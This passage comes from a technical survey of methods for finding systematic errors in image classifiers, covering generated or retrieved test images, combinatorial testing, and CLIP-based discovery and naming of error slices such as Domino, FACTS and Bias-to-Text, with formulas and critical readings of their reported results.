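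The search can only follow up on errors that the bare prompt produces, and Imagen seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt asks for it. When Wiles and colleagues asked for Persian cats walking in snow, the bad-error rate was 8.15%, nearly 13 times the rate for the green background that the search had found. Imagen can also overrepresent rare features. About 9% of its crayfish images included a blue crayfish, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

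### Covering combinations without trying them all

One way around this is to list the conditions in advance. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) do this with PromptAttack, the method they present in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. An expert lists attributes and their possible values, and a template turns each combination into a prompt. The list for minivans has four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which make 18,720 combinations. At 16 pictures per combination, a full test of this one class would take 299,520 pictures.

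They reduce the number with *combinatorial testing*, a technique from software engineering. The idea is that most failures depend on only a few attributes at once, so it is enough to cover every combination of values for any two or three of them. Suppose that viewpoint, colour, size, weather and background have four values each, numbered 1 to 4. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations, but 16 prompts cover every pair of values. In this table, each cell is one prompt, and its three digits give the size, weather and background:

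| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 | Colour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Viewpoint 1** | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| **Viewpoint 2** | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
| **Viewpoint 3** | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
| **Viewpoint 4** | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

For any two attributes, each pair of values appears in exactly one prompt. For example, the only prompt with size 3 and weather 1 has viewpoint 2 and colour 4. Covering every pair takes at least 16 prompts, because viewpoint and colour alone form 16 pairs and each prompt contains only one of them.

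A table this evenly balanced is called an *orthogonal array*, and some lists of attributes don't have one. Colbourn's *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* describes the looser version that software testers use, in which each combination must appear at least once but some may appear more often than others.

A set of prompts that covers every pair of values can still miss a failure that needs three particular values. Any three attributes in the example have 64 combinations, and the 16 prompts include only 16 of these, so such a failure has a one-in-four chance of being in the set. Covering every triple takes 64 prompts. Metzen and colleagues do this, which took 1,230 prompts and 19,680 pictures for the minivans. That is close to the minimum, since the three longest lists alone form 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170 triples.

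For each prompt *z*, they generate 16 pictures and take the median shortfall in the classifier's confidence in the right label:

$$R(z) = \operatorname{median}_i \big(1 - p(y \mid x_i)\big)$$

The prompts with the highest *R* are the suspected failures. Because *R* uses the median, a few badly drawn pictures can't push a prompt to the top. A search for one particular mistake uses the vision model's confidence in that wrong label instead.

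A test of PromptAttack's coverage used 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background, and used CLIP to classify what each picture showed. Among 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car", the rarest combination made up less than 0.01%. When the prompts named the combinations in equal numbers, every combination made up at least 0.5%. In another test, a CLIP-based classifier was altered to fail on one chosen combination, such as red vans in a forest. With 16 pictures per prompt, PromptAttack ranked that combination at or near the top.

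Its most striking find on real classifiers was that a ViT-B classified 300 of 1,000 pictures of a small orange minivan, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as snowplows. Changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan picture did not cause the error, so a search that varied one property at a time would have missed it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the error occurs because snowplows are more often orange and in snow, and because a rear view hides the absence of a plow.

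They also found 16 real photographs that matched the description, and each classifier called between six and eight of them snowplows. This is better evidence than the generated pictures alone, but they report no comparison with real photographs of other minivans. ConvNeXt had called only 1% of the generated minivans snowplows, compared with 25% for VGG16, an older network, and the researchers took this as a sign that the pictures were sound. The gap was much smaller on the photographs, where ConvNeXt made the mistake six times and VGG16 eight times.

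Metzen and colleagues also used the method to test whether classifiers would score pictures of people higher for "ape" than for the human label, a racist error that Google Photos made in 2015. One model made this error on up to 25% of the pictures for some prompts, the worst of which described old African men with long hair. The generated men looked much alike, so the researchers think the failure may apply to a narrower group than the prompt describes.

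Sometimes the prompt describes the pictures poorly. Several models scored worst on a prompt for minivans "in front of sunny people", but many of the resulting pictures contained no people. Stable Diffusion also tended to produce good lighting when prompted for "lightning". An engineer who relied on either prompt would collect the wrong photographs to fix the problem.

### Making the pictures resemble the dataset

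A generated image may match its description and still differ from the dataset in ways the description didn't specify. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of the plates. This was mostly because Stable Diffusion's plates are nearly always empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them, rather than because of the grass.

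To correct this, they teach the generator a new word for each class. The method, *textual inversion*, leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts only the vector *v* that stands for the new word. It uses the class's training photographs, paired with prompts such as "a photo of a *v*", and looks for the vector that best helps the generator predict the noise in them:

$$v_c = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \text{“a photo of a } v\text{”}) \rVert^2$$

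Learning the new word takes 3,000 training steps per class. The word can then be used in ordinary sentences, so "a photo of a *v* in the grass" produces images of ImageNet-style plates of food on grass. On these images, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 90% to 75%. When the researchers asked for empty plates, it fell to 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that emptiness was the cause.

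Wiles and colleagues would compare the grass pictures with Stable Diffusion's pictures of ordinary plates. That should also have shown that the grass was not causing the errors, because the classifier does badly on both. But it would not have explained why the classifier does badly, and the classifier already fails on nearly every picture, so its accuracy could not have dropped much further.

Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to discard generated pictures that don't show the class or the requested change. They set the class threshold so that 80% of real ImageNet pictures would pass. Of the generated pictures, 80% passed both checks for "in the grass", 48% for "in the rain" and 30% when the picture also had to include a person, so some tests need nearly three times as many generated pictures as others to yield the same number of usable ones.

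They used 23 such changes to compare many classifiers. Models that did better on ordinary pictures also tended to do better when the background changed, but this tendency was much weaker when the lighting changed. The method doesn't suggest what to test, so the user has to think of cases like the empty plate.

### Starting from a description of the task

A language model can suggest which attributes to test. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) gives the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 a short description of the task and the name of a class. The model proposes attributes that might matter and possible values for each. For birdhouses, it proposed shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. It then writes a caption for each value, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse".

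Instead of generating pictures from the captions, Guimard and colleagues search for existing ones, either on Bing or in a collection of 12 million web images that they rank with CLIP. They take 20 pictures per caption and treat the caption as the label, so the method needs no labelled data. If *A*<sub>j</sub> is the classifier's accuracy on pictures with value *j*, and the attribute has *n* values, the bias score is

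$$\varphi_j = A_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} A_k$$

or the accuracy for that value minus the average accuracy for the others. A ViT, for example, did better on rectangular birdhouses and worse on spherical ones.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets in which people had already labelled attributes such as hair colour or pose. They counted an attribute as a known bias if it changed the classifier's accuracy on a class by more than five percentage points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the Bing version found 12.3% of the known biases. It found another 6.9% but got the direction wrong, and it missed the other 80.8%. Bias-to-Text, an earlier method that describes a classifier's errors on labelled photographs, found 4.5%.

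On the ImageNet pictures, the method found between 7.5% and 11.2% of the known biases with the right direction, and between 7.2% and 12.0% with the wrong one. When it found a known bias, it was no better than chance at telling which way the bias went.

Most misses happened at the first step, where Llama failed to propose 71% of the known biases on CelebA and about 67% on ImageNet. Llama may have proposed some of these in different words, since a program matched its proposals to the known biases by similarity of meaning. A looser matching rule raised hits on CelebA to 22.7%, but also raised wrong-direction matches to 17.3%.

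The search for pictures adds more errors. LLaVA detected both the right class and the right attribute in fewer than half of the pictures, although it was unreliable on the ImageNet attributes. The sample is also so small, at 20 pictures, that one extra mistake lowers accuracy by five points, the threshold for reporting a bias. Guimard and colleagues found that 67% to 83% of the biases their method reported weren't in the human labels, and they count these as new discoveries. Some probably are, but a threshold that a single picture can cross will also produce many false alarms. A few proposals made no sense, such as testing whether a classifier recognises lighthouses when the lighthouse is absent.

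### What each method needs

All four methods can treat the audited model as a black box, since they need only its outputs. They differ in what the user has to supply and in how many pictures they use:

| Method | The user supplies | Pictures needed | What controls the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Class names | 1,200 to 9.1 million per failure rate | Class name and a caption of earlier errors |
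| Metzen and colleagues | Class names, attributes and values | 19,680 for the minivan test | A prompt that sets five attributes |
| Vendrow and colleagues | Training photographs and the change to test | Depends on how many pass the CLIP checks | A learned word for the class and a described change |
| Guimard and colleagues | A task description and class names | About 570 per ImageNet class | A search query |

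Measuring very rare errors takes the millions of pictures in the first row. An engineer looking only for failures that affect several percent of pictures needs far fewer. The method of Guimard and colleagues requires the least user input and the fewest pictures, but it gives the least control over what the pictures show. Vendrow and colleagues found that a Bing search for plates with utensils returned mostly empty plates, so a search engine can introduce the same hidden difference as a generator.

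Parts of these methods can also be combined. A language model could draft PromptAttack's attribute lists, and learned words could replace the plain class names in PromptAttack's prompts. But combinatorial testing covers only combinations of listed attributes, and Llama's lists left out about two-thirds of the known biases.

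## Grouping errors with CLIP embeddings and naming the groups

Other methods group the mistakes that the audited model has already made on labelled photographs. The hard part is working out which errors belong together and what they have in common. Several methods use CLIP embeddings for both tasks.

### How Domino finds a slice

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, was the first method to both find error slices and describe them in words. It needs labelled photographs that the audited model didn't train on, along with the model's predictions for them. It embeds every photograph with CLIP, sorts them into groups, and looks for a phrase that fits each group.

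Ordinary clustering would group the pictures by content, whether or not the model got them right. Adding each picture's error score to its embedding as one more number often fails to fix this, probably because the other numbers drown it out. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead fit a *mixture model*, which treats the data as if a simple random process had produced it. For each photograph, the process picks a slice *S*<sub>j</sub>. It then draws an embedding *z*, a true label *y* and a prediction *ŷ* from that slice's own distributions. The embeddings scatter around a centre in a bell curve, and the labels and predictions follow fixed percentages. The program looks for the slices that make the real data most probable, by maximising

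$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k} P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

It does this by alternating between estimating how likely each photograph is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to match those estimates.

Raising the exponent γ produces slices that contain more errors but are less coherent. The program first compresses the embedding to 128 numbers, so *P*(*z*) is a product of 128 factors, while the label and the prediction contribute one factor each. Suppose a photograph's embedding fits slice A 400 times better than slice B, but its wrong prediction has a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. With γ = 1, the prediction's factor is only 4 times larger for B, so the photograph goes to A. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, it is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times larger, so the photograph goes to B. They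 advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the slices contain too few errors.

The program fits 25 slices and returns those in which class percentages differ most between the true labels and the model's predictions. On its own, this rule would miss a slice that was half cats the model called dogs and half dogs it called cats, because the percentages would match. The program discourages such mixtures by starting each slice from a single combination of true and predicted label.

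### Finding the phrase

The average embedding of a slice mostly reflects its class. For a slice of misclassified dog sleds, the closest phrase would probably be "dog sled", which the user already knows. Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class and looks for the phrase *t* that best matches what is left:

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; E_T(t)\cdot\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}\big)$$

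The phrases come from a list that the user prepares. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia into "a photo of …". For faces, they had a language model fill the blanks in 30 templates and kept 10,000 of the results. For chest X-rays, they used about 160,000 passages from doctors' reports. Each ImageNet phrase has only one word filled in, so the list could include "snow" or "orange" but not a description of the orange minivan in a snowy forest that Metzen and colleagues found.

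### How often it works

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 problems with known answers. Most use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays, and 30 use recordings of brain activity. In each one, they altered the training data so that a model would do badly on a particular slice, either by making a subclass rare, linking the label to an irrelevant attribute, or mislabeling part of a class. They then trained a model and kept the problem only if the model did worse on that slice.

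Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first description was the slice's exact name or a synonym for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with wrong labels. The name or a synonym was among the top ten descriptions for 57%, 55% and 49%, respectively.

In their tests on trained models and photographs, CLIP embeddings found slices no better than embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images alone. Both beat the audited model's own internal features by nearly 15 points of precision at 10. So a good general-purpose image network may be enough to find slices, and CLIP's training on language matters mainly for naming them.

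The second comparison is with a simple baseline that groups images with the same true and predicted labels. On photographs, it beat Domino's mixture model on correlation slices, which make up more than half of the photograph problems. This makes sense for a model like the collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest drains. The cases it misses mostly lack drains, and its false alarms are mostly healthy patients with drains, so the labels and predictions already separate the slices. On the other two types of slice, the mixture model's precision at 10 was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method.

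### A direction of failure

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) look for one direction in CLIP space along which a class's images vary in difficulty for the audited model. For each class, they train a linear *support vector machine*, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones. The direction is the vector *w* at right angles to this boundary. An image with CLIP embedding *z* has the score *w*·*z* + *b*, where *b* is a constant. The audited model is likely to misclassify images with low scores.

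This invented example uses two dimensions instead of hundreds. An age classifier recognises old men as old but gets old women wrong. The old men's photographs lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the old women's at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best boundary is the vertical axis, so *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0. A new photograph at (−0.6, 0.3) scores −0.6, which puts it on the failing side.

To name the direction, Jain and colleagues compare each candidate caption *c* with a plain reference caption *r*, such as "a photo of a person". They score only what the candidate adds:

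$$\text{score}(c) = w\cdot\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

Suppose that *r* lies at (0, 4) in the example:

| Caption | Position | *c* − *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a woman | (−0.8, 4.2) | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.97 |
| a photo of a person with glasses | (0.2, 4.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.22 |
| a photo of a man | (0.9, 4.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 |

"A photo of a woman" has the lowest score, so it becomes the description of the failure. All the captions lie well above the photographs, but this doesn't affect the result because the subtraction removes their shared height.

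In a real version of this test, Jain and colleagues trained an age classifier on celebrity photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most examples of one subclass, such as beavers, from each of 20 broader classes, such as aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for the reduced subclass first for 80% of the classes and in the top two for 95%. Each class had five candidate captions, so random guessing would have scored 20% and 40%.

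They also applied the method to datasets without planted failures. On ImageNet, they found that a classifier's accuracy on tench, a kind of fish, depends on whether a person is holding it. On chest X-rays, they looked at patients without fluid around the lungs. Images taken from front to back, as is common when a patient is too ill to stand, made up 38% of this group, 55% of the audited model's errors and 60% of the images that the method flagged. These figures imply an error rate of about 18% on front-to-back images and 9% on the others, a gap just short of the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues use. Checking how the misclassified images were taken would have revealed most of this pattern without the method.

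The method gives only one direction per class, so if a class has several unrelated failures, it finds the most prominent one or a blend of them.

### Why a sentence can stand in for a picture

Both methods compare images with sentences, even though CLIP's image and text embeddings are far apart. In training, an image only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so all the images can gather in one region and all the texts in another. This separation is called the *modality gap*. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) measured it on the COCO photographs and their captions. The average distance between a photograph and its own caption was 1.18, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine of about 0.3, or an angle of 72 degrees.

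Text is still useful because the gap is nearly the same everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the gap within each class of object, it had almost the same length each time (0.88, give or take 0.04), and its direction had a cosine of 0.94 with the overall average. It is also roughly at right angles to the directions in which images differ from one another. Write an image vector as *x* = *y* + *g*, where *y* is its caption's vector and *g* is the gap. For a linear classifier with weights *w*,

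$$w\cdot x = w\cdot y + w\cdot g \approx w\cdot y$$

provided that *w*·*g* is close to zero. It should be, because all the training images have nearly the same position along *g*. Putting weight on that direction wouldn't help to tell them apart, and the usual penalty on large weights removes it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the gap is exactly constant.

A constant gap does not harm Domino either, because moving every phrase by the same vector adds the same amount to each score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the gap is less constant for single pairs of images and captions, where the cosine with the average direction is only 0.70. The part of the gap that varies between pairs does not cancel out and can change which phrase ranks first.

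Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to recognise 80 kinds of object, then tested it on CLIP's text vectors for captions. Its macro F1 score, which counts both missed objects and false alarms, was 67.9 out of 100 on images and 54.3 on captions. When they subtracted the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the caption vectors, the score on captions rose to 61.7. Some of the remaining loss is probably unavoidable, because captions leave out many of the objects in a picture.

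They then used sentences to look for failures without any test images. One classifier had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of the birds had the matching background. Another had learned shapes from orange triangles and green squares only. The table compares the accuracy that they predicted from sentences with the accuracy on actual pictures:

| Slice | Predicted from sentences | Measured on pictures |
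|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | 99.5% |

The predictions for birds are very good. For shapes, they identify the two worst slices but are far too low for the others. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correctly identified failure because the classifier had never seen one, but the classifier recognised nearly all of them. Across all slices, the correlation between accuracy on sentences and accuracy on pictures was between 0.68 and 0.79. When they replaced the sentences with 20 images per slice generated by Stable Diffusion, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.59.

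This method works only on classifiers built on CLIP's embeddings or those of a similar model, and someone has to write the list of attributes. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) avoids both limits by using CLIP as a proxy for the audited model and generating the attributes with a language model. The result depends on how well the proxy approximates the audited model.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap and whether to remove it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes one explanation that traces the gap to the networks' random starting weights and another that rejects this. According to *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), changing the gap can help or harm. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) finds that the gap differs substantially among open versions of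 CLIP that are about equally good at matching images with captions, so a better model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap.

### Amplifying the shortcut first

A large network can memorise the few training pictures that break a shortcut, which makes its reliance on the shortcut harder to see. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, deal with this by training a second model that relies on the shortcut more heavily. They use the same training data but add a strong penalty λ on the size of the weights *W*:

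$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(h_W(x),y)\big] + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_2$$

The penalty forces the model to learn a simple rule, and in a biased dataset the simplest rule is often the shortcut. They try several penalties and choose the one for which the model's confidence in the right label varies most within each class. Such a model is confident in the right label for birds on grass, for example, but in the wrong label for birds on water. On one dataset, the gap in accuracy between training pictures that fit the shortcut and those that didn't was 0.1 percentage points for the ordinary model and 23 points for the amplified one.

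They then fit a mixture model like Domino's, but separately for each class. They replace the predicted label with the amplified model's full set of output scores, which also show how close the model came to each of the other answers.

FACTS and Domino did equally well on two easy datasets with one or two slices to find. NICO++ was a harder test, with six classes of photograph in six settings, such as grass, water or dim light. Each class appeared mostly in one setting, and each of its five rarer settings counted as a slice, making 30 slices to find. In the most biased version, precision at 10 was 0.62 for FACTS, 0.27 for Domino and 0.19 for the method of Jain and colleagues.

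That last average is close to 0.20, the highest possible for a method that returns one group per class, because the method has to share its top ten images among five true slices. Nearly all of its top ten images were therefore exceptions, but it couldn't sort them into kinds.

FACTS relies mostly on the amplified model, whose output scores gave a precision of 0.58 without CLIP, while CLIP embeddings alone gave 0.38. The amplified model reveals slices where a correlation in the training data doesn't hold. The audited model may still perform well on some of these, so an auditor has to measure its accuracy on each slice. FACTS also needs the training data, which outsiders seldom have. Yenamandra and colleagues looked only for failures caused by such correlations and tested only ResNet-50.

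### Grouping by neighbours

Domino's bell curves assume that similar pictures form a rounded cloud. If they lie along a curved band instead, two pictures can be close in a straight line but far apart along the band. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, therefore connect each image to its *k* nearest neighbours in CLIP space and use these links to measure coherence. Let *q*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i*, and 0 otherwise. The *manifold compactness* of a slice *S* is

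$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S} q_{ij}$$

which is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If the slice has 100 images and each has six of its nearest neighbours there, the score is 6.

To find a slice, they give each image a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and solve

$$\max_w\; \sum_i w_i\,l_i + \lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

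Here *l*<sub>i</sub> is the audited model's loss on image *i*, a measure of how wrong it was, and α limits the slice to a set share of the *n* images. The first sum favours errors, the second favours neighbouring images, and λ sets the balance between them. Removing the first slice and repeating the search gives another slice.

They tested the method on 886 publicly available problems of the kind that Eyuboglu and colleagues created:

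| Precision at 10 (%) | Correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

The method also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence because the method maximises compactness. The precision scores are better evidence because they depend on the benchmark's predefined slices.

The method uses losses rather than predicted labels, so it also works for detectors. On a set of driving photographs, it found a group of night scenes in which a detector's score for pedestrians was 54, compared with 71 overall. On celebrity photographs, it found a group of people with blond hair for whom a hair-colour classifier was right only 34% of the time, compared with 76% for blond people overall. The sample Yu and colleagues show from this group is all men, which they had to notice themselves because the method doesn't produce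 descriptions.

### When the phrase is wrong

A method can find a coherent slice and still describe it badly. Domino always returns the highest-scoring phrase, even if no phrase on its list fits. If a slice is small and close to its class average, subtracting that average leaves a short vector whose direction may be mostly noise. Some phrases may also score well against almost anything. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) discusses such vectors, called *hubs*, which are among the nearest neighbours of many others.

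Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran Domino on six ImageNet classes, including bananas, brooms and lemons, to compare it with AdaVision, the interactive testing tool they introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*. They tested a large, accurate classifier, ViT-H/14, and the weaker ResNet-50. Domino returned five slices for each class. In one version of the test, the phrases naming the slices came from templates filled in by a language model or with Wikipedia text. In the other, a captioner described every image in a slice, and the program chose the caption closest to the slice's average embedding.

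They judged 61.6% of the template phrases and 33.3% of the captions to be nonsense or unrelated to the class. For sandals, one phrase was "a photo of skiing at sandal". Several phrases treated the class name as a surname, as in "a photo of violinist jenny broom". The captions were normal sentences, but one described a group of lemon images as "three oranges and an apple on a white background". Some of the phrases they accepted were also odd, such as "a photo of munitions and broom", for which they could find no pictures.

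For the remaining phrases, they collected 50 new photographs each from a huge web collection and counted the classifier's failures:

| Failure rate (%) | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain phrase, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Domino, templates | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, captions | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet's own test photographs | 11.5 | 23.7 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's phrases do little better than the baselines, which is a little harsh for ViT-H/14. The fairest comparison is with the plain phrase, because its photographs come from the same collection as those for Domino's phrases, and because ImageNet's labels count some reasonable answers as errors. ViT-H/14 failed five to six times as often on pictures that matched Domino's phrases as on pictures that matched the plain phrase, but it still got more than 90% of the Domino pictures right. On average,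 neither version of Domino reached a ten-point gap for either classifier. The failures that people found with AdaVision had failure rates of 28% and 57%.

The test was also very hard for Domino. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, and at ViT-H/14's failure rate about six of them would be errors. Domino had to fit 25 candidate slices to those 50 photographs, or two per slice. With the usual γ of 10, the slices it returned contained no errors, so Gao and colleagues raised γ to 40. Eyuboglu and colleagues had planted their slices, so there was always a real pattern to find. Their naming rates of 35% to 41% are therefore probably too optimistic for an accurate model with a small test set. But that combination is common in practice, and Domino gives no warning when it has too little data.

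A sensible phrase can also describe the pictures without explaining the errors. One caption was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. Konforti and colleagues object that these methods explain the audited model's errors with a separate model that has no connection to how the first one reaches its answers. A reader may then blame the chair or the woman when neither matters. Experiments with users would need to test whether people draw the right conclusions from such slices.

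*PRIME* (2023) criticises the grouping step itself, because images that are close in an embedding space may differ in meaning. More recent work keeps the grouping but replaces the list of phrases. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the class average from each image's embedding before clustering, so that the clusters reflect the surroundings more than the object. It then shows a vision-language model a collage of pictures from each cluster and asks for five words in order of importance. This should avoid phrases like "skiing at sandal", because the model can see the pictures and choose its own words. But the prompt requires five words for every cluster, even if its pictures have nothing important in common.

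## Describing the images first, then searching the descriptions

Domino groups the errors first and then looks for words that fit each group, so it can give a good group a bad name. Other methods first turn the images into words, using a captioner or another vision-language model, and then look for the words that are associated with errors. A slice made up of all the pictures tagged "white" and "sitting" has an accurate name, provided the tags are right. But the search can't find a property that the descriptions leave out.

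### Keywords from captions

Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced, is the simplest of these methods. For each class, a captioner describes the images that the audited model got wrong, and a standard program picks out the keywords. Many keywords describe only the class. Captions of misclassified waterbirds contain the word "bird", but so do captions of correctly classified ones. Kim and colleagues therefore use CLIP to score each keyword *a*:

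$$s(a) = \underset{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{mean}}\cos\big(E_I(x),E_T(a)\big) \;-\; \underset{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}{\text{mean}}\cos\big(E_I(x),E_T(a)\big)$$

Here *D*<sub>wrong</sub> is the set of images of the class that the model misclassified, and *D*<sub>correct</sub> is the set it classified correctly. A keyword scores high if it fits the images in *D*<sub>wrong</sub> better than those in *D*<sub>correct</sub>. As with Domino, a constant modality gap cancels out.

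For a classifier that had learned to associate waterbirds with water, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "woods" 2.24, while "bird" scored −0.09 and "pond" −0.27. (A cosine can't exceed 1, so these are presumably multiplied by 100.) "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's label for the background, "land".

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weak evidence, because both numbers measure how well the same CLIP similarities separate the same errors from the same successes. Their retraining test is more convincing. They used the keywords to group the training images, then trained new classifiers with a method that prioritizes the worst group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 48% to 90% for blond hair and from 63% to 91% for birds, about as high as with the true group labels.

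The keyword "flower" came up for ImageNet images of ants that CLIP had misclassified as bees. Wiles and colleagues had found a similar confusion between flies and bees.

Other keywords pick out the right pictures but can't be taken literally. "Cave" came up for wardrobes in low-income countries because many of the photographs show dark rooms. "Window" came up for pictures with artificial frost added, which look like photographs taken through a window. But "bee", which came up for the class "fly", was literally correct for some of the pictures, which showed bees and had the wrong label.

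The choice of captioner affects the details. Five captioners all produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but the default one was the only one to produce "rainforest" and one of two that missed "ocean". Kim and colleagues warn that captioners trained on web pictures may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

### Tags and their combinations

Bias-to-Text scores each keyword separately, so it doesn't search for properties that cause errors only in combination. Tags make that search easier, because every image gets a value for each attribute on the same list. In *HiBug* (2023), ChatGPT suggests the attributes and a vision-language model labels the images. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reports faults in those tags. The values for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices, and the values for "wheel" mixed shapes with colours.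 Most attributes also described the main object and ignored its surroundings.

HiBug2 prompts a GPT model for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It does this by having the model compare pairs of images from the dataset and suggest what could make the task difficult. It then draws up a list of values for each attribute and has the model tag every image. Tagging takes about six seconds per image, but with 50 queries running at once, the whole process takes about half an hour for 10,000 images.

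With 72 attributes, the most that Chen and colleagues tried, and three values each, there are 1.6 million ways to combine three tags. Most of these combinations match few images or none. Adding a tag can never make a slice larger. If only six images have the tags "white" and "lying down", no slice that adds a third tag can contain more than six. The program therefore drops every slice with fewer than ten images and adds tags only to those that remain. It can't drop a slice for having good accuracy, because that slice may contain a smaller one with very poor accuracy. For combinations of four tags, this search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

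Chen and colleagues call a slice an error slice if the model's accuracy on it is at least 20 percentage points below the model's average. On five ImageNet classes of bear, including teddy bears, they found 1,086 error slices for ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another vision-language model. In one of BLIP's error slices, it mistook black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence. They found 4,808 error slices for a detector of cars and pedestrians.

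Many of these slices share most of their images, so they are not thousands of separate faults, and with so many slices tested, some will look bad by chance. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, and its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84% to 86% on images from slices that shared one of the tags, but fell from 83% to 79% on images from slices that shared neither.

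A few wrong tags will not change the average accuracy of a large slice much. But in a slice of ten images, two model errors that wrong tags put there are enough to lower the accuracy by 20 points and create a false error slice.

The slices help in choosing new training data. Adding 500 images that matched the worst slices raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for random images and 83.2% for images chosen with HiBug's tags. The better tags therefore added only 0.7 points over HiBug's.

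### Having a language model read the sentences

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, keep sentences whole and leave it to a language model to find the pattern. They don't need a caption for each image, only a collection of sentences about similar images, such as radiology reports. They first fit a function π that translates the audited model's internal features Φ(*x*) into the space of a CLIP-style model. Then they subtract the average for the errors in a class from the average for the correctly classified images:

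$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{wrong}\big]$$

The program retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences whose vectors best match Δ. These should describe properties that are present in the images the model classifies correctly but missing from the ones it gets wrong. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and writes hypotheses about what the audited model relies on, with several test sentences for each. The program scores every image against the test sentences and treats low-scoring images as lacking the property. If the error rate on those images is at least ten percentage points above the rate for the class, the program reports them as an error slice.

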